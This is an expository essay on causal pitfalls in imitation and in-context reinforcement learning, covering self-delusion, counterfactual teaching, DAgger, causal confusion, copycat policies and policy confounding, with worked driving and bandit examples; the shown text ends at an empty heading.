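In 1933 William Thompson studied how to compare two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He proposed giving each drug to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one, as *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) recounts. If the evidence so far makes drug A better with probability 0.8, then 80% of the next patients receive A. The other 20% receive drug B, which guards against abandoning a good drug after a few unlucky results. This method is now called Thompson sampling and is widely used. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes applications from product recommendation to reinforcement learning.

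Thompson's method follows from the control rule. The rule is a sum over hypotheses, which an agent can sample from in two steps. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, then does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. If the expert always pulls the best arm, the agent pulls each arm with the probability it assigns to that arm being the best, which is Thompson's proposal. Ortega and colleagues stress that the method is usually presented as a rule of thumb for exploring, but here it follows from imitating an expert without knowing what the expert knows.

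An agent that conditions on its own actions can use the same two steps, but its beliefs are wrong. In Thompson sampling, when an arm gives no reward, the agent lowers its probability that the arm is best and tries the others more often. As the evidence grows, the agent explores less without anyone setting a schedule. If the agent counts its own pulls as evidence, it can raise an arm's probability simply because it pulled that arm, and it may stop exploring before it has found the best one.

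Treating actions as interventions removes the delusion but does not make the agent optimal. In the five-armed bandit, the corrected imitator gradually comes to behave like the expert, which pulls a worse arm 40% of the time. Its average reward therefore approaches 0.55 per pull, while always pulling the best arm would average 0.75.

The corrected agent can also learn slowly. Ortega and Braun describe two environments, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive presses of button A and another that requires k consecutive presses of button B. An agent that plans its experiments presses A k times and then knows which environment it is in. An agent using the control rule draws a new hypothesis before every press, so it presses A and B at random until it makes k identical presses by chance. This takes on the order of 2ᵏ presses, or roughly a thousand instead of ten when k = 10. Keeping the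 same hypothesis for several steps can help, but may fail if the environment changes over time.

The control rule loses much less performance on ordinary bandits. Ortega and Braun tested it on ten-armed bandits over 1,000 games of 1,000 pulls each. It improved more slowly at first than the Gittins index, a method that calculates in advance how much each arm is worth exploring, but both eventually reached about the same level. The Gittins index required several hours of advance calculation, and the control rule required none.

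### What self-delusion requires

Self-delusion arises only when the demonstrator knows something that the model does not. If the expert in the bandit pulled arms at random, P(a | θ) would be 1/5 whichever arm was best, so it would cancel out of the calculation, and conditioning and intervening would give the same beliefs. With the payout rates above, an unrewarded pull raises the model's belief that the arm is best if the expert pulls the best arm in more than three of every seven rounds. If the expert pulls it less often than that, the belief falls, but by too little unless the expert is guessing. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to hidden factors that the expert knows only in part and that change during an episode.

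This error also requires that the model lack the expert's information. If a label on each box shows its contents, the model already has θ when it chooses, so its choice cannot add false information about θ. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to identify the task without an explicit label. For example, if a camera image plainly shows ice, a car has little left to infer from its own speed.

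A false belief persists only if the outcomes are too uninformative to correct it. Suppose the best arm pays with probability 0.95 and the others with probability 0.05. An unrewarded pull of arm 3 then lowers the belief in it from 0.20 to 0.07, even if the model conditions on the pull. The correct value is 0.01, but a firm belief in a wrong arm still tends to collapse within a few rounds. Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of the expert and of the bandit separately. The policy that conditioned on its own actions matched the expert only when the expert's choices were more random than the payouts. Delusions were largest when the expert's choices had little randomness and the payouts had a lot.

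They identify another risky case, in which the hidden factor always affects the expert's behaviour but only sometimes affects what happens. For example, a driver who knows about ice slows down everywhere, but the car may slide only when it brakes or turns. Suppose the driver in the icy road example chooses a speed separately for each stretch of a trip, still going slowly with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 on a dry road. An imitating car that cannot see the ice picks its first speed at random. If it goes fast and counts this as evidence, its estimated probability of ice drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and its probability of going fast on the next stretch rises to 0.82. After two fast stretches, its estimated probability of ice is about 1%, although it has learned nothing about the road.

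Finally, the problem arises only when the model chooses its own actions. When it only watches an expert, conditioning on the actions is correct, and dropping P(a | θ) would discard useful evidence. When an expert and a model take turns, the right update depends on who produced each action. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, attributes the problem to confusing data from inside the model with data from outside it, which leads to wrong inferences because the two call for different updates. Dialogue with a language model mixes both kinds of data, since the text the model continues contains its own sentences and the user's.

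### How large the effect is in practice

Ortega and colleagues concede that self-delusion may be a minor problem in many practical domains. If the observations reveal enough about the task and the expert's intentions, the two posteriors will be nearly the same. The argument therefore does not imply that every policy cloned from an informed expert will fail. The similarity of the posteriors also helps explain why agents trained on recordings can work well, particularly in games and simulators where the screen or sensors show most of what matters.

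The effect can still matter in tasks more complex than bandits. Vuorio and colleagues tested three simulated control tasks in which only the expert had full information. In a moon-landing game, for instance, the controls for the left and right engines were sometimes swapped, and only the expert knew when. In all three tasks, plain cloning did much worse than cloning by a model that received the hidden information. However, the researchers had deliberately added randomness to the environments, which made the expert's actions a clearer clue to the hidden information than the outcomes were. The experiments therefore don't show how common the failure is in tasks that weren't designed to provoke it.

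Language models also tend to repeat themselves. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model ten of its own earlier attempts at a programming task, each with its score. The model reproduced the lowest-scoring attempt in 2.5% of new answers, compared with 0.7% when it saw no earlier attempts. The effect of the scores was in the right direction but only about 14% as large as the effect of seeing the attempt at all. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that models playing bandit games often repeat the most frequent action in their context even when it earns a low reward, and that further training by reinforcement learning reduces this tendency but does not eliminate it.

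Self-delusion could produce this behaviour, but so could a simpler tendency to copy whatever text is present. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to test whether the behaviour depends on how well informed the people who produced the training data were. Kwon and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments covered only small and mid-range models.

Where the effect is large, correcting it after training is hard. Dropping P(a | θ) is easy in the bandit because we wrote down each factor separately. A trained sequence model gives only the probability of the next element given the whole history, and that number combines the evidence from past actions with the evidence from past outcomes. The recordings alone do not show how to separate the two, just as the log of speeds and accidents could not show whether driving slowly causes accidents. A repair therefore needs information from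 outside the recordings. Counterfactual teaching obtains it by letting the model act during training and asking an informed expert what the right action would have been.

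## Training a model to treat its own actions as interventions

Counterfactual teaching, as Ortega and colleagues describe it, needs a set of tasks, usually simulated, and an expert that acts well in each of them once it has the hidden information. The learner needs a memory, such as a recurrent network or a transformer that reads the whole history. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a task θ at random. Show it to the expert but not to the learner.
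2. Have the learner give a probability to each action, based on the history so far.
3. Sample an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
4. Ask the expert which action it would have taken at this point. Penalise the learner with the log-loss for that action.
5. Discard the expert's answer. Add the learner's own action and the resulting observation to the history, and return to step 2 until the episode ends.

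The name comes from step 4, which penalizes the learner only for giving too little probability to the action the expert would have taken, not for the action the learner took. The learner can also be trained to predict each observation with the usual log-loss, which Ortega and colleagues call factual teaching. They suggest that the action penalty may be enough for a learner that only has to act.

Training improves a network by calculating a gradient, which shows how a small change to each of its parameters would change the penalty. The program must block the gradient at each sampled action so that later penalties don't affect how training adjusts the probabilities of earlier actions. Otherwise, the network could reduce its total penalty by choosing actions that make the expert's later answers easy to predict, even if the expert would seldom choose those actions.

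### Why the learner stops treating its actions as evidence

In the earlier icy-road example, the expert driver goes fast on each stretch with probability 0.1 on ice and 0.9 on a dry road. Half of 1,000 trips are icy and, for simplicity, the car gets no other sign of ice. The table counts the trips that begin with a fast stretch and shows how often the expert would go fast on the next one.

| Who chose the first speed | Fast starts on ice | Fast starts on dry road | Expert would go fast next | Share |
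|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 50 | 450 | 410 of 500 | 0.82 |
| Learner | 250 | 250 | 250 of 500 | 0.50 |

A model trained on recordings learns the upper figure, which is correct only when the expert is driving. A learner that picks its first speed without knowing the road surface makes fast starts equally often on both surfaces, so the expert's answers average 0.50, which is the interventional prediction. No one has to tell the network about ice or remove P(a | θ) from a formula, because the learner's past actions in this training data carry no information about the road.

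Ortega and colleagues prove the general case. The average penalty at step t is a cross-entropy between the learner's probabilities and

P(expert's action | do(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

averaged over the histories the learner produces. The learner's own action probabilities affect how often each history occurs, but they do not depend on θ, so they cannot change the target within a history. The penalty is therefore lowest when the learner's probabilities equal the interventional ones. The proof assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, and a network flexible enough to represent the solution.

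A model needs more training to handle histories that mix the learner's actions with someone else's. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol and its intervened version as two different symbols. Three binary symbols can then form 64 histories instead of 8 if each symbol may come from either source.

### DAgger asks for the same labels

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had introduced a similar procedure, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. It trains a policy on recordings of an expert, lets the policy act, asks the expert for the right action in the situations the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. They designed it to keep small errors from building up in cloned policies by showing the policies how to recover.

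Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly has little need of that cure. But if the expert has hidden information, the learner still needs the expert's answers in the situations the learner itself reaches. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes counterfactual teaching as equivalent, under log-loss, to FORWARD, a predecessor of DAgger. Vuorio and colleagues found that in the three control tasks where plain cloning suffered from self-delusion, DAgger soon performed nearly as well as an imitator that received the hidden information.

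Swamy and colleagues also analyze how well a learner can do when it starts each episode without knowing the hidden factor. They assume that this factor stays fixed during an episode and that the history eventually reveals what the learner needs to know about it. They compare the learner's average reward per step with the expert's as episodes become very long. For a learner trained on its own histories, the gap is at most the error that remains late in the episode, multiplied by a constant that reflects how much reward the expert loses in recovering from a mistake. For a learner trained only on the expert's histories, the bound adds up the errors from all steps, including the early ones that no learner could avoid without knowing the hidden factor. This bound is tight in some problems, where the learner's error on recorded histories shrinks to zero but its own performance never recovers from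 the early mistakes.

The test used a five-armed bandit with yes-or-no feedback that was sometimes wrong. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert after 2,000 pulls wherever the feedback carried any information. The learner that conditioned on its pulls matched the expert in only part of the range, and a slight change in the expert's or the feedback's error rate could make it fail. Where it failed, it kept pulling the first arm it had chosen indefinitely and was right in one episode out of five.

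The bandit calculations were exact, but neural networks showed a similar pattern. In one simulated running task, only the expert knew the target speed, and the learner saw whether it was running above or below that speed. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and with the history it eventually predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

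### Why recordings cannot replace the expert

Counterfactual teaching and DAgger both require an expert who can answer questions during training. Suppose a company has a million recorded drives but no access to the drivers, and it tries to run the training loop from the recordings. In one recording, the driver takes the first stretch slowly, so the label for the learner's first action is "slow". The learner samples "fast". The recording does not show whether the car would have slid at that speed, or what the driver would have done next.

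If the program always continues a fast start by switching to another recording that also started fast, the learner will acquire the same false belief as before. The driver started slowly in the first recording, so the road there was icy with probability 0.9, while the road in the second was dry with probability 0.9. The driver's next action after the switch will therefore be "fast" 82% of the time.

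Ortega and colleagues note that the problem persists even if the data contain every possible sequence of actions and observations, because a matching sequence may come from a task with a different value of the hidden factor θ. In 2021 they called learning from demonstrations alone an open problem and said it would require assumptions about θ. Later work has explored which assumptions are enough.

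### When copying works despite hidden information

Some hidden information is harmless. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) study a single decision whose reward does not appear in the data. They assume that we know the causal graph but not the strengths of its arrows. They call the expert's performance imitable if we can use the data to compute a single policy that obtains the expert's reward distribution in every world that fits the graph and the data.

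Their test is a version of the back-door condition. Given only the graph, imitation is possible if and only if the imitator can observe a set of variables z that blocks every back-door path between action and reward. The imitator should then copy P(a | z).

Their example uses drone footage of a motorway. The drone records positions and speeds but not the brake lights of the car in front, which the driver can see. If the brake lights affect both the driver's action and how good that action is, the test fails. In a toy version with two values per variable, the expert always gets a reward of 1, while a policy that copies the recorded frequencies exactly gets 0.5, no better than chance. If the brake lights influenced the driver but not the reward, copying would be safe.

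Giving the imitator more information can make it perform worse. In a second version, the footage also shows whether a car on the left is braking, which depends on both the brake lights ahead and the weather. The weather also affects the reward. The recorded driver's speed is unrelated to the weather, but an imitator that uses the left-hand car as a clue to the brake lights makes its own speed depend partly on the weather. In a simulation based on real motorway data, Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions was 0.0018 when the imitator ignored the left-hand car and 0.2937 when it used every available input.

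Imitation may still be possible when the graph alone rules it out. If the action affects the reward only through some recorded quantity, we can look for a policy that gives this quantity the same distribution as under the expert, provided the data and the graph determine how the policy affects it. In a test where the action affected the reward through images of handwritten digits, this method reduced the distance from 0.1900 to 0.0634. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the theory to influences that exist only in some circumstances. For example, a speed limit that the imitator cannot see does not affect a driver stuck in traffic.

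These results require someone to draw the causal graph, which is feasible for five variables on a motorway but much harder for a stream of camera images. The theory also covers only a single decision, so it leaves out learning by acting. Brake lights change from moment to moment, so learning that they were on earlier may be of little use. But ice that covers the whole route affects every later stretch, and a car can detect it from how the wheels respond.

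### Inferring the hidden factor from its effects

Vuorio and colleagues use that possibility to replace the expert with access to the environment. Their method trains three networks in two stages. In the first stage, the learner explores using its own policy. An inference network estimates the hidden factor θ from the history, and a dynamics network uses the estimate to predict the next state. Because the exploring policy has no access to θ, the inference network can learn about θ only from how the environment responds.

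In the second stage, the inference network estimates the hidden factor in each of the expert's recordings from the environment's responses. A policy network then learns to imitate the expert given the state and the estimate. In the icy road example, exploration would teach the inference network how a car moves on ice. It could then identify the icy trips among the recordings, and the policy would learn that the driver goes slowly on those. The finished system updates its estimate after every movement of the car and uses it to choose the next action.

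In the five-armed bandit, the method closely matched the exact interventional policy. In the three control tasks, it clearly outperformed plain cloning, and it equalled DAgger in two and came close in the third without querying the expert. Vuorio and colleagues also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy to collect it. This can also overcome hidden information in theory, but their version beat plain cloning only in the moon-landing game and did worse in the other two.

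The method assumes that the hidden factor stays the same throughout an episode, so it would not suit a long drive over changing roads. It also requires exploration, and the researchers did not try to reduce the amount of data it needs.

They also prove that recordings alone can be enough under much stronger conditions. There must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long and with a fixed hidden factor, and every action must occur infinitely often in every state within each recording. Each recording then shows both how its environment works and what the expert does there, so it can serve as a complete hypothesis. A new agent weights each recording by how well its environment predicts the outcomes of the agent's own actions, without treating its choice of those actions as evidence. It then imitates the experts in proportion to those weights.

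The bandit expert nearly meets these conditions, since it pulls every arm at least 10% of the time and a long game shows which arm is best. The prize-or-frog expert does not, because it never opens the wrong box. The proof therefore requires action coverage within every recording, which consistent experts rarely provide. Swamy and colleagues argue that preventing the problem requires interaction with the environment, which seems right for most recordings of competent people.

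### When the expert is also missing information

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) adds a second kind of hidden factor, which neither the expert nor the imitator can see. In its example, airline staff use forecasts of seasonal demand to set profit margins, and changing operating costs then shift the ticket prices. The data contain neither the forecasts nor the costs. If costs stay high for several days, they raise both the recent prices and today's price, so a cloned policy would learn to charge more after high prices, even when the staff did not intend to.

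Two assumptions make the staff's intentions recoverable. The hidden noise must simply add to the intended action, and noise at one moment must be independent of noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago, hₜ₋ₖ, then helps to predict the present situation but says nothing about the present noise. Statisticians call such a variable an instrument. The method looks for a policy π that satisfies

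E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

which means that, whatever the older history was, the differences between the recorded actions and the policy's actions average out to zero. The noise averages out too, and the expert's intended action remains.

Shao and colleagues trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps each. In the ticket task, plain cloning scored about as badly as random actions. Their method did best in that task and on three simulated robots. Its advantage shrank as k grew, because older history is less informative about the present. At k = 20 in the ticket task, the method did about as well as one that ignores the expert's private information.

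The method needs no exploration and no expert to query during training, but the data generally cannot confirm the chosen k. Shao and colleagues also warn that the additive assumption often fails in medicine. The method does not fully remove self-delusion either. It tries to learn the expert's average intended action given the history, and in the recordings that history includes the expert's earlier actions, which are still evidence of what the expert knew. The proven upper bound on lost reward includes a term for private information that the history does not reveal, and the bound grows with the square of the episode's length.

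### Learning a new task from the context window

A trained transformer can use examples in its context window, the stretch of history it can process at once, to adapt to a new task without any change to its weights. Two designs use this ability for reinforcement learning, and both avoid self-delusion mainly through the choice of training data.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Each training example contains a set of interactions with a task, a state from that task, and the optimal action in that state as the label. The examples don't identify the task, and the network learns to predict the label from the interactions. In a new task, it starts with an empty context, samples actions from its predictions, and adds the resulting interactions to the context.

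The labels come from someone who knows the task, as in counterfactual teaching, but the actions in the context must be chosen without that knowledge. Lee and colleagues call the context data compliant if each action depends only on what its chooser had observed so far. Random actions are compliant, and so are those of an ordinary learning algorithm. The learner does not have to generate them. Lee and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly trained network, all compliant data sets that cover the same possibilities lead to the same model, because P(a | θ) cancels out in each. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) likewise finds that the target for this design does not depend on which algorithm collected the context, although it can in general.

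*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains that the resulting model implicitly performs posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. The proof for longer tasks requires a small change to the training. Posterior sampling keeps the same drawn task for a whole episode, so the model stays consistent with its draw by conditioning on its own earlier actions in the episode as if the optimal policy for the real task had chosen them. This is the update that causes self-delusion, but here it is useful and lasts only until the episode ends. The actions then join the context data, where they no longer count as evidence, and the model draws a new task.

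On five-armed bandits, the model explored about as well as Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. In the game Dark Room, an agent must find an invisible goal in a 10-by-10 grid. Given recordings of random play with an average return of 1.1, the model achieved an average return of 61.5 on goals absent from its training. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert play into the training contexts, the data were no longer compliant and the model learned a different strategy. That strategy worked better on new recordings that also contained expert play, where the actions really were evidence.

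Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin, Wang and colleagues introduced in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), needs no optimal labels. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks and saved each learner's whole history, from its first poor attempts to its final skilled ones. They trained a transformer with plain log-loss to predict the next action in these histories. To predict well, the transformer had to predict how the learner would improve.

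Algorithm distillation is behaviour cloning from demonstrators that started out with no more knowledge of the task than the imitator. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026), a recent continuation of this work, defines the source algorithm as a rule that maps the information gathered so far to action probabilities. Given that history h, the choice of action a doesn't depend further on the hidden task θ, so P(a | θ, h) = P(a | h). Conditioning on past actions therefore gives the same result as intervening on them, and recorded demonstrations are sufficient for training.

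Laskin and colleagues used 2,000 histories for their grid games and 4,000 for a three-dimensional maze. The model kept improving within its context window on new tasks, provided the window covered two to four episodes. In the maze, it came within 13% of a system that had learned to adapt through a billion steps of trial and error. An identical model trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the tests. Self-delusion would explain that failure, but so would the absence of exploration in the expert recordings, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

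In practice, the histories only roughly meet the condition. The source learner in the grid games consisted of 100 copies that practised in parallel and shared what they learned, but each saved history covered only one copy. Each copy therefore acted partly on experience missing from its own history. Laskin and colleagues credit this arrangement with making the distilled model learn faster than its source, but it also means that past actions again provide some evidence. This probably did little harm, because reaching the goal in these games shows with certainty where it is.

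The main drawback is the amount of data needed. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that Algorithm Distillation may require thousands of separate reinforcement learning runs. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer can make better use of such runs. Lee and colleagues took contexts from the histories of 80 learners in Dark Room and used the trained agents' actions as labels instead of optimal actions. The model performed about as well as one trained with optimal labels, and better than Algorithm Distillation trained on the same data.

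## Copying a cue that accompanies the expert's action

An imitator can also go wrong when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and it predicts the driver's actions well. On the road it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car is already braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the view of the road, and it drives well.

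Causal confusion occurs when an imitator relies on an observed cue that accompanies the expert's actions but does not cause them. Here the imitator sees both the pedestrian and the light, but wrongly relies on the light. In self-delusion, by contrast, the problem arises because the expert knew something that the imitator cannot see.

An invented example shows why the mistake barely affects prediction error. In 10,000 recorded frames, a driver brakes for pedestrians 50 times, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if there is a pedestrian" matches the driver in every frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only in the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 100 errors, so the rule is right 99% of the time, but a car that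 follows it never brakes because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

De Haan and colleagues used the brake light as an illustration and ran their experiments on simpler tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to the imitator's input, in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. Networks trained with and without this addition both reached almost zero error on expert recordings that they had not trained on. As the number of demonstrations grew, the scores of the networks without the previous action approached the expert's, while the networks with it needed many more demonstrations or failed to catch up. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but played worse than the network without it.

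De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from a study by Wang and colleagues of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving the imitator the car's past path improved its prediction score on recorded drives from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, with a wide spread, and a supervisor had to intervene more than twice as often.

### Finding the real causes by experiment

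Recordings may not show which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action, which had been added to the input, shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action, compared with 0.38 and 0.71 bits for the two real causes. A standard causal discovery method would check whether each input still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. All three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs was a cause. The method fails here because the previous state and action already determine the present state.

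De Haan and colleagues therefore use experiments, which they call targeted interventions. They divide the input into n factors and train one network to imitate the expert with random selections of factors switched off. This gives a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible selections. They then run some of these policies and record the total reward of each episode. A linear regression estimates how much each factor helps or hurts, so the search does not have to try every selection.

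In MountainCar and Hopper, this method identified the real causes. After tens of episodes, its reward approached that of an imitator that had never received the misleading input. A competing method, in which the agent practises until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes in Hopper. For the Atari games, a second network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 factors. The search then removed the effect of the on-screen number in two games and reduced it in the third.

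When practice is too dangerous, the method can instead ask the expert what to do in the situations where the candidate policies disagree most. In MountainCar and Hopper, a small number of answers closed part of the gap, whereas DAgger needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games.

The method also depends on the factors being separate. When the researchers mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each number contained a bit of every factor, the reward fell from −137 to −145 after practice and from −140 to −165 after expert answers. A camera image does not come already separated into factors, and de Haan and colleagues left realistic driving to future work.

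Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, also look for inputs to ignore, but without using rewards or asking the expert further questions. In their method, an experimenter chooses the state in which an episode starts, so no earlier action by the expert can have produced that state. This method too requires the input to be divided into separate factors. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never discards a real cause, and they tested it on two simple control tasks.

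### Repeating the last action

Giving a policy past observations can have the same effect as showing it a dashboard light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. The recorded driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one frame, but when it drives the car itself, it never sets off because its own previous action was always to brake.

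The network can copy the expert's last action without receiving it as input, because two successive images show whether the car is moving. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and they expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals them. A longer context then makes the last action easier to recover, which lowers prediction error, but copying that action makes the car drive worse.

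The test used six simulated robots. The experts had full information, but the imitators received only the joint positions in the current and previous frames. For each policy, a separate network predicted the next action from the previous nine actions alone. Its predictions were more accurate for the imitators than for the experts on all six robots. In Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Imitators whose actions were easier to predict relative to the expert's also tended to earn less reward. Some imitators trained to make a robot run never started to move.

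In five of the six tasks, imitators that received two frames still earned more reward than those that received one, because a single frame does not show how fast the joints are moving. The aim is therefore to keep the information from earlier frames while discouraging the shortcut.

Wen and colleagues discourage the imitator from copying the previous action by training it against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover that action from the imitator's internal features. The imitator learns to predict the expert's next action while making the adversary fail. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so training does not push the imitator to discard information the two actions share. In Hopper, this method raised the imitator's prediction error from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the total amount of information in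 the features raised the reward to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. The method needs only recordings, but it did not significantly improve imitators that worked from images.

### Confusion or feedback

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that imitators rely on such cues but dispute the causal explanation. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the imitator could observe every variable that influenced the expert, so there was no hidden confounder. P(a | s) and P(a | do(s)) were therefore equal for the expert's action a in any state s that the recordings covered, and a flexible enough network with enough varied data would learn the right policy. On this view, the failure comes from limited data or a limited network, and feedback makes it worse because each mistake changes the learner's next input in a way that makes another mistake more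 likely.

If a policy makes errors at a rate ε on the expert's recordings, the number of errors over T steps of its own driving can grow in proportion to T²ε. If it can learn from the expert how to recover in one step, the number grows only in proportion to Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the policy could be wrong at every step in the first case, but only about once in the second.

Spencer and colleagues report that, with stronger training and different networks, cloning performed reasonably well on tasks where earlier papers had found it weak. They also gave the imitator the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done. With 25 demonstrations, this made little difference in CartPole, MountainCar or the running robot HalfCheetah. The average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 in Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 in Ant, although individual results varied widely. The extra input is therefore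 not always harmful, but the experiment does not rule out causal confusion in the harder tasks.

Three experiments would help to separate the accounts:

- **Edit the cue in a recorded frame.** If switching the brake light on in an otherwise unchanged image makes the policy brake, then it relies on the light even without feedback. If editing has no effect but the car still drifts off course, ordinary error accumulation is more likely.
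- **Add varied demonstrations and enlarge the network.** If the failure disappears while the light remains visible, limited data or a limited network caused it. The results of de Haan and colleagues are mixed here, since some of their imitators caught up with more demonstrations and others did not within the range tested.
- **Change the weights of the recorded frames and keep the cue.** Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which situations the learner reaches, then giving similar recorded frames more weight. A car that ignores pedestrians will often meet one with its brake light off. The 50 frames in which the driver began to brake would then count for much more, and the rule based on the light would no longer predict well.

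If the third experiment succeeded, nobody would need to know which input was the real cause. It can succeed only if the expert sometimes visited the situations the learner reaches. Spencer and colleagues prove guarantees for this method but had little chance to demonstrate an improvement, because plain cloning already did well on the standard tasks. They also accept that if the expert used information the learner lacks, the failure can persist even with unlimited data.

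### Whether self-delusion is a separate problem

Ortega and colleagues say in a footnote that self-delusion is unrelated to "the problem arising from observational confounding". The footnote does not cite de Haan and colleagues or Wen and colleagues. Whether causal confusion is also separate from self-delusion depends on what the imitator can see.

If the camera shows the pedestrians, the two problems are separate and need different remedies. A flexible network can learn to ignore the brake light if it is trained on more varied recordings, but the imitator in the prize-or-frog game can't learn which box holds the prize from any number of recordings.

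Now suppose the camera shows the dashboard but never the pedestrians. The driver brakes in 950 of the 1,000 frames with the light on and in 50 of the 9,000 frames with it off. The best possible imitator therefore brakes with probability 0.95 when the light is on and about 0.006 when it is off. It brakes about as often and for about as long as the driver, but at moments unrelated to pedestrians.

When this imitator brakes by chance, its own action turns on the light. It then predicts as if a driver who could see the road had braked, which would make the probability of a pedestrian ahead 0.95. The actual probability is still 0.10. This is self-delusion, and it occurs because the model's own action returns to its input through the visible cue. The footnote's claim is therefore too strong when the learner lacks information that the expert had and can infer past actions from what it sees.

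Swamy and colleagues attribute the repeated steering, braking and acceleration in earlier driving studies to missing information, and treat "copycat problem" and "self-delusion" as two names for the same behaviour. But an imitator can copy the brake light even when it has a full view of the road. In the robot tests by Wen and colleagues, the imitators did not receive joint speeds or external forces, although they could estimate the speeds from two successive positions. Their failures could therefore have come from missing information, a shortcut or both.

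The dispute is harder to follow because papers use "confounder" differently. Swamy and colleagues use "unobserved confounder" for information that only the expert has, while Shao and colleagues write that the same setting contains no hidden confounders, apparently because the expert can see the factor. A more useful test is to retrain the imitator with the expert's information. If the failure disappears, as it largely did in the control tasks of Vuorio and colleagues, missing information was at least part of the cause.

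### Correlations that an agent creates itself

Learning by trial and error does not fully prevent this kind of mistake. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) built a small maze in which a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals is correct. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 points for every step. It can remember the signal, but it soon settles on an upper path for green and a lower path for purple. From then on, it can infer the signal from its position, so its network can stop using its memory of the signal.

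The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other, and the agent could no longer choose the correct goal. In its recent experience, arriving at the green goal had always earned a point, but an agent placed there regardless of the signal may gain or lose a point. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy created the correlation between position and signal.

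This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent's own experience is free of hidden confounding, because that result applies when the agent uses its full history, and here the network had discarded the relevant part. The problem can also occur when the environment is fully observable. In another maze, the agent could see which row it was in but learned to ignore this because its usual path never left the top row. It failed when a diversion sent it to the bottom row.

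Training on broader experience helped prevent the failure. PPO, a method that learns only from the current policy's experience, failed in all three mazes tested. DQN, which also learns from stored experience of earlier policies, continued to work after the change. But DQN began to fail in the first maze too when the researchers reduced its store from 100,000 steps to 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the failure in that maze, but was not always enough in another, where the agent had to remember whether it had collected a key. Suau and colleagues did not test how common the problem is outside such small examples.

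*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes policy confounding from causal confusion in imitation, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlation. Policy confounding can still lead to causal confusion. A log of the trained agent's play would contain the same link between position and signal, and an imitator trained on it could learn to ignore the signal without exploring the maze.

### Shortcuts in robot policies

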